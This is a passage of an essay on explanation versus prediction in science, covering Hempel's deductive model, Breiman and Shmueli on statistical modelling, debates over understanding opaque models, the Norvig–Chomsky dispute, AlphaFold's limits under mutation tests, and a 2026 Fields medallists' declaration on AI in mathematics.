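Fit to known data is the easiest standard to meet, because a model can store the data, as Norvig's handshake table does. Explanation is the most disputed standard. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers thought explanation had the same logical form as prediction.

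### Hempel's thesis and the flagpole

The classic version of that view is in Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They treated an explanation as an argument that deduces a description of the event from general laws and facts about the circumstances. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises, because the heat first reaches the glass, widening the tube, and then the mercury, which expands much more than glass. Anyone who has the laws of expansion and the facts about the thermometer can deduce both movements.

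Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the argument needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true.

A prediction has the same form as an explanation. The argument explains an event that has already happened and predicts one that has not. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" fails this test, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

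They also took an example from linguistics. Northern French dialects have many words for "bee", while southern ones have essentially one. In Roman times, southerners said *apicula* and northerners *apis*, which wore down to the single sound *é*. Very short words tend to disappear because listeners mistake them for something else, so northerners replaced *é* with various other words. The general law about short words is only a tendency, and the explanation would not have allowed a confident prediction.

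Critics soon found arguments that meet all four conditions and explain nothing. In an example that philosophers credit to Sylvain Bromberger, a flagpole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *s* when the sun stands at an angle *a* above the horizon:

s = h / tan a

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. The pole's height and the sun's angle explain the shadow's length. We can also calculate the pole's height h from the shadow's length s and the sun's angle a, using h = s × tan a, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is ten metres tall. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

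Michael Scriven attacked the thesis with an example of explanation without prediction. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a form of paralysis and dementia, but most people with untreated syphilis never do. Syphilis therefore explains a patient's paresis, although no doctor could have predicted it. By 1965 Hempel firmly defended only half of the thesis, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and Scriven's example counts against that half. Hempel left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

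Intervention separates the good arguments from the bad ones in the flagpole and barometer cases. A taller pole casts a longer shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow does not shorten the pole. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the difference as P(storm | low needle) against P(storm | do(low needle)), where "do" means that somebody sets the needle by hand. Suppose that air pressure is low on one day in five, that storms follow on 80 per cent of those days and 5 per cent of the others, and that the needle always tracks the pressure. The first probability is then 0.8. If somebody holds the needle down every day, the second is

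0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2

A model trained on the harbour master's records would give 0.8 in both cases. More records of the same kind would not help, because the pressure moved the needle in all of them.

### Breiman on accuracy and information

In *Statistical Modeling*, the article from which Norvig took his title, Breiman (2001) gave statistics two goals, prediction and information about how nature connects inputs to responses. He thought the best way to reach the second was to succeed at the first, and advised statisticians to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

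Breiman's views came from thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast ozone in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. Breiman had seven years of data with more than 450 weather variables. He fitted equations to the first five years and tested them on the last two. He counted the project a failure because the equations gave too many false alarms.

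In another project, the agency wanted to detect chlorine in a chemical from the weights of the fragments it breaks into. Breiman turned the known signs of chlorine into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and a program arranged them into a decision tree that was right 95 per cent of the time. The project succeeded by combining statistics with chemists' knowledge, the kind of combination Chomsky recommended for language.

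Breiman also explained why a good fit does not pick out one explanation. If an analyst wants the best equation that uses five of 30 measurements, there are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1 per cent of the smallest, although they imply that different measurements are important. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. It is a problem for anyone who infers an explanation from a model because it fits, including a linguist whose model is simple and elegant.

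Breiman's main evidence that more accurate models give better information about what they model was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time. Two of the 19 measurements looked most important in the regression, but a new regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Breiman then tried a *random forest*, in which many decision trees, each grown on a random selection of the data, vote on the answer. Its error rate was 12.3 per cent, and it ranked two other measurements as most important, either of which gave an error rate of 14.3 per cent on its own.

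The more accurate method did give better information about which measurements mattered for prediction. But the sample is small, and the gap between the two methods is about eight patients. The statistician Bradley Efron, who had worked on the same records, asked in his published comment what it means to call a measurement "important". A blood test can predict death even when changing its result would not help the patient.

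David Cox, another statistician who commented on Breiman's article, accepted that a black box might be best for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where future conditions resemble those in the data. But he pointed out that people often want to predict what will happen under different conditions, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10 per cent fewer X-rays. He thought such predictions became increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalled first thinking that Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them, though the article did not explicitly use the word "cause".

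### Shmueli on why a false model can predict better

Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) explicitly distinguishes three kinds of statistical modelling. *Explanatory modelling* tests causal hypotheses, *predictive modelling* forecasts new observations, and *descriptive modelling* summarises data compactly without either aim.

She showed that the two aims can call for different models even when the data are the same. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

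expected error = variance of the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

Bias comes from using the wrong form of model, and variance comes from estimating the model from only a sample of data. Someone who wants an explanation tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants a prediction tries to keep the combined error from both small and may accept a false model to do it.

For example, suppose the yield of a plot depends on rainfall and on which of two kinds of seed the farmer sows. The better seed adds 0.2 units to the average and the worse one subtracts 0.2, while chance variation between plots has a variance of 1. Leaving the seed out of a model adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected squared error. A model that includes the seed has to estimate its effect. With 20 plots, half sown with each kind and spread evenly over wet and dry land, the uncertainty in that estimate adds 1/20 = 0.05,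 so the model that leaves out a real cause predicts better. With 100 plots the uncertainty adds only 0.01, and the model that includes the seed predicts better.

When data are scarce, predicting better than rival models is weak evidence that a model is true. This worry matters much less for models trained on trillions of words. But however much data there is, a model can still predict well without explaining what it predicts, as a barometer does with storms.

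Shmueli's practical example is the contest that Netflix, then a DVD rental company, ran from 2006 to 2009 to better predict how customers would rate films. The AT&T team that led the contest for two years found that information about actors and directors did not improve its best models. A film's cast presumably affects whether people like it, so a researcher who wanted to explain taste would have to include it. For prediction, past ratings evidently already contained the same information.

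She concluded that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are separate dimensions, and that researchers should report both. Evolutionary theory explains a great deal, although nobody can test it by forecasting in the usual way. Sailors navigated by Ptolemy's false astronomy until recent times. Her history also includes a case that is awkward for Chomsky, who regards Galileo as the founder of explanatory science. Descartes wrote a scathing review of Galileo's *Two New Sciences*, complaining mainly that Galileo had not identified the causes of what he studied, which is much the same standard Chomsky applies to statistical models.

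### Understanding and opaque models

An explanation that nobody can follow would not satisfy Chomsky. The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an accurate and consistent explanation of it that rests on an *intelligible* theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without an exact calculation. Anyone who pictures a gas as molecules hitting the walls of a box can see that heating the box raises the pressure, without using the gas law. People generally have to run a large neural network to find out what it will do.

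Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on who is trying to understand it. Huygens and Leibniz found it absurd that the Sun should pull on planets across empty space, but later physicists grew so used to the idea that they considered it exceptionally clear. De Regt uses this history to argue that standards of understanding change. If so, people may come to understand a network that baffles everyone today, and Norvig has some reason to say that people can gain insight by studying how a model behaves.

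A theory can also be easy to grasp but leave out a great deal. *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* gives the example of Chomsky's 1981 proposal that each language has a yes-or-no setting for whether speakers may drop a pronoun. Spanish speakers say "Tengo hambre", literally "have hunger", while English speakers say "I'm hungry". Norvig objects that English speakers drop pronouns too, as in "Can't complain". A defender could answer that English allows this mainly at the start of a sentence (nobody says "She thinks can't complain"), whereas Spanish has no such limit. The languages do differ, then, but a single yes-or-no setting doesn't fully describe how.

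In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that people can learn about the world from a model whose workings they cannot follow, as long as they have evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. She called the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty* and argued that it, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding.

Two of Sullivan's examples are image-recognition networks. One learned to classify skin cancers from about 130,000 pictures and did as well as dermatologists. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding of which lesions are dangerous. The other network guessed whether people were gay from photographs on a dating website, and its makers took the result to support a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan replied that nothing connects the network's guesses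 to hormones, since it may have picked up on grooming or the way people pose. The networks are equally opaque, but only the first has outside evidence connecting its predictions to what it is supposed to explain. Suzuki and Sugawara cite Sullivan's later view that such models can serve the same purpose as the deliberately unrealistic toy models scientists have long used.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart answered that Sullivan is right only if "understanding" means something fairly weak, such as knowing which features go with which outcome. They argued that to understand why the outcome occurs, people also need to understand the network. All three agree that predictive success alone is not enough, but Sullivan thinks researchers can supply what is missing through ordinary experiments, without first working out how the network operates.

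### Norvig on engineering and "why"

Norvig counts engineering success as evidence, though not proof, of scientific success, because it shows that "something is working right". He also described switching to probabilities after about 14 years of trying to make language programs work with logical rules. He saw his colleagues doing the same and nobody going the other way.

Chomsky gave Katz an example that supports Norvig's position. Until his childhood, he said, people regarded chemistry as a mere device for calculating the results of experiments, because nobody could reduce it to physics. Quantum physics then accounted for chemistry, which stayed almost unchanged, so the earlier physics had been wrong. The accurate calculations had been a sign that chemists had discovered something real.

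Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well even though it wrongly put the Earth at the center, so a useful model can still be false. How much usefulness proves depends on the claim it is meant to support. A program that translates well must have captured regularities that connect French and English, because otherwise it would fail. But it could do so in a way unrelated to how people speak, so its success is much weaker evidence about the human mind.

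Norvig's financial measure is weaker still. He admitted that it might seem crass, but observed that the intellectual offspring of Shannon's theory bring in several trillion dollars a year, while those of Chomsky's theories bring in well under a billion. But Shannon's theory applies to sending any kind of signal, and telephone companies make their money without a model of English. Chomsky's classification of grammars also became standard in the design of compilers, the programs that translate programming languages into machine instructions, and it is hard to say how much of the software industry's revenue should be credited to it.

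Norvig also argued that science cannot address the deepest "why" questions. His example is the American television presenter Bill O'Reilly, who argued for God in 2011 by saying that nobody could explain the tides. Critics pointed out that the gravity of the Sun and Moon explains them. Norvig thought O'Reilly would then ask why gravity works as it does, or why anything exists, and wrote that only mythmaking, religion or philosophy can address such questions. He added that Chomsky, with his interest in "the deep whys", completely agreed with O'Reilly.

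Norvig's comparison is unfair to Chomsky. Hempel and Oppenheim began their essay by saying that answering "why?" is one of the foremost aims of all rational inquiry. They showed that a regularity can itself be explained. For example, light bends in water because it is a wave, and all waves of that type bend in the same way. Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the Earth. Norvig himself answers a "why" question in the same passage when he says Venus has no moons because it is too close to the Sun for a stable lunar orbit. Chomsky asks the same ordinary kind of question when he asks why "can" goes with "swim" in "Can eagles that fly swim?" Norvig is right that each explanation relies on some law it does not explain, so the questions must stop somewhere, but that is no reason to leave Chomsky's question unanswered.

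### Hao on the social side of success

The computational linguist Sophie Hao thinks both sides overlook why a field of research flourishes. In *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success* (2025), Hao asks why Piantadosi declared Chomsky's approach refuted in 2023 rather than in 2019, when OpenAI publicised its text-writing models. Hao argues that the commercial success of ChatGPT prompted Piantadosi's paper more than any intellectual advance did.

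Hao says that generative linguists see their only purpose as explaining language to one another, and that no science has ever succeeded on those terms alone. The theory that microbes cause disease and fermentation explained a great deal, but Hao, following the sociologist Bruno Latour, says it also succeeded because it was useful to doctors, public health officials and colonial authorities in nineteenth-century France. Generative linguistics developed with American defence funding. Much of the early funding at MIT was for research on machine translation, and it stopped when the government began to demand a clear military use.

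Hao also suggests that a field that values only explanation may come to reward analyses that make readers feel they understand more than they do. Vague terms and idealised data can have this effect because they make an analysis easier to follow. Research with other goals can correct this. For example, computational linguists who needed data for their programs have built collections of thousands of sentences, each with a full grammatical analysis. These collections test a theory far more severely than a few chosen examples do.

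The argument about rigour is stronger than the historical argument, because it concerns whether theories are any good rather than why they spread. Microbe theory was useful to doctors because microbes do cause disease. Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics had the full support of the Soviet state for years, but crops did not grow as he predicted. Hao does not claim that popularity makes a theory true. The conclusion is mainly advice to linguists, who could lose their jobs and students even if no one refutes their theories.

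### AlphaFold

Hao notes that Kodner and colleagues would not count corporate research as science, because companies aim for profit. The Nobel committee evidently disagreed in 2024, when it gave half of the chemistry prize to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, a trained model that predicts protein shapes.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and measuring that shape can take months or years. The 2020 version of AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures and also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a change in one often survives only if the other changes to match, so pairs that change together probably touch.

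The main test of protein structure prediction is a contest called CASP, in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet published. The score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom.) AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4, and a prediction with 80, 92, 98 and 100 per cent of its amino acids within those distances would score 92.5. According to *Deep Learning-Driven Protein Structure Prediction and Design* (2025), the public database of AlphaFold's predictions began with more than 360,000 structures from 21 species. It later grew to more than 200 million.

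AlphaFold is outstanding at predicting new data and extremely useful, but it explains little about folding because it predicts a protein's final shape, not how the chain reaches it. In the 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 amino acids could sit in only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

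AlphaFold could have learned some of the physics that holds a folded protein together. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate shapes without the related sequences it normally uses, and found that it was good at telling accurate candidates from inaccurate ones. They argued that it had learned an approximate energy function, a rule for how stable each shape is.

Later tests were less encouraging. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, which predict a protein's structure and where small molecules attach to it. They took an enzyme that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every amino acid around the ATP with glycine, the smallest one. This removed most of the contacts that hold the ATP in place, but the models still put it there. The researchers then replaced the same amino acids with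 a bulky one that leaves no room for ATP. The predictions were still biased towards the old position, in some cases with atoms overlapping. A model that had learned the forces between atoms should have moved the ATP elsewhere.

*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) describes a broader test of intervention, on pairs of proteins that differ by a mutation. At the site of the mutation, the average size of the predicted change in shape had a correlation of about 0.75 with the average size of the measured one. But the predicted changes were also strongly correlated with the slight differences between pairs of measurements of the same unmutated protein. Some parts of a protein vary more than others, and a model that has learned which parts they are will get a fairly high correlation without predicting the effect of the mutation. The researchers concluded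 that the predictions near the site resembled this ordinary variation and did not capture the mutation's effect.

These are hard tests for a model that learned mostly from natural proteins, and DeepMind had warned users not to rely on AlphaFold for the effects of single mutations. But they are also the kind of case Cox had in mind, where someone changes something and the old data no longer apply. By Sullivan's standard, biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions to work out, for instance, how an enzyme grips its target, because years of comparison with experiments connect those predictions to the shapes of natural proteins, but no evidence as strong connects the model to the physics of folding.

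### The Fields medallists' declaration

In mathematics, people can be certain that a result is correct without understanding it. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

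An earlier medallist, William Thurston, had made a similar point in 1994 about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about whether the proof was right had little to do with it.

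A famous problem is a good proxy for understanding as long as solving it takes new ideas that other people can use. If a machine can solve it without passing on such ideas, a solution no longer guarantees understanding. This resembles Chomsky's complaint about fitting a corpus, but a fitted model can be accurate and still have the mechanism wrong, while a proof is a chain of valid reasons, however long. Mathematicians can also look for a shorter proof. By 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas had reduced the four-colour proof to 633 cases, though they still needed a computer to check them.
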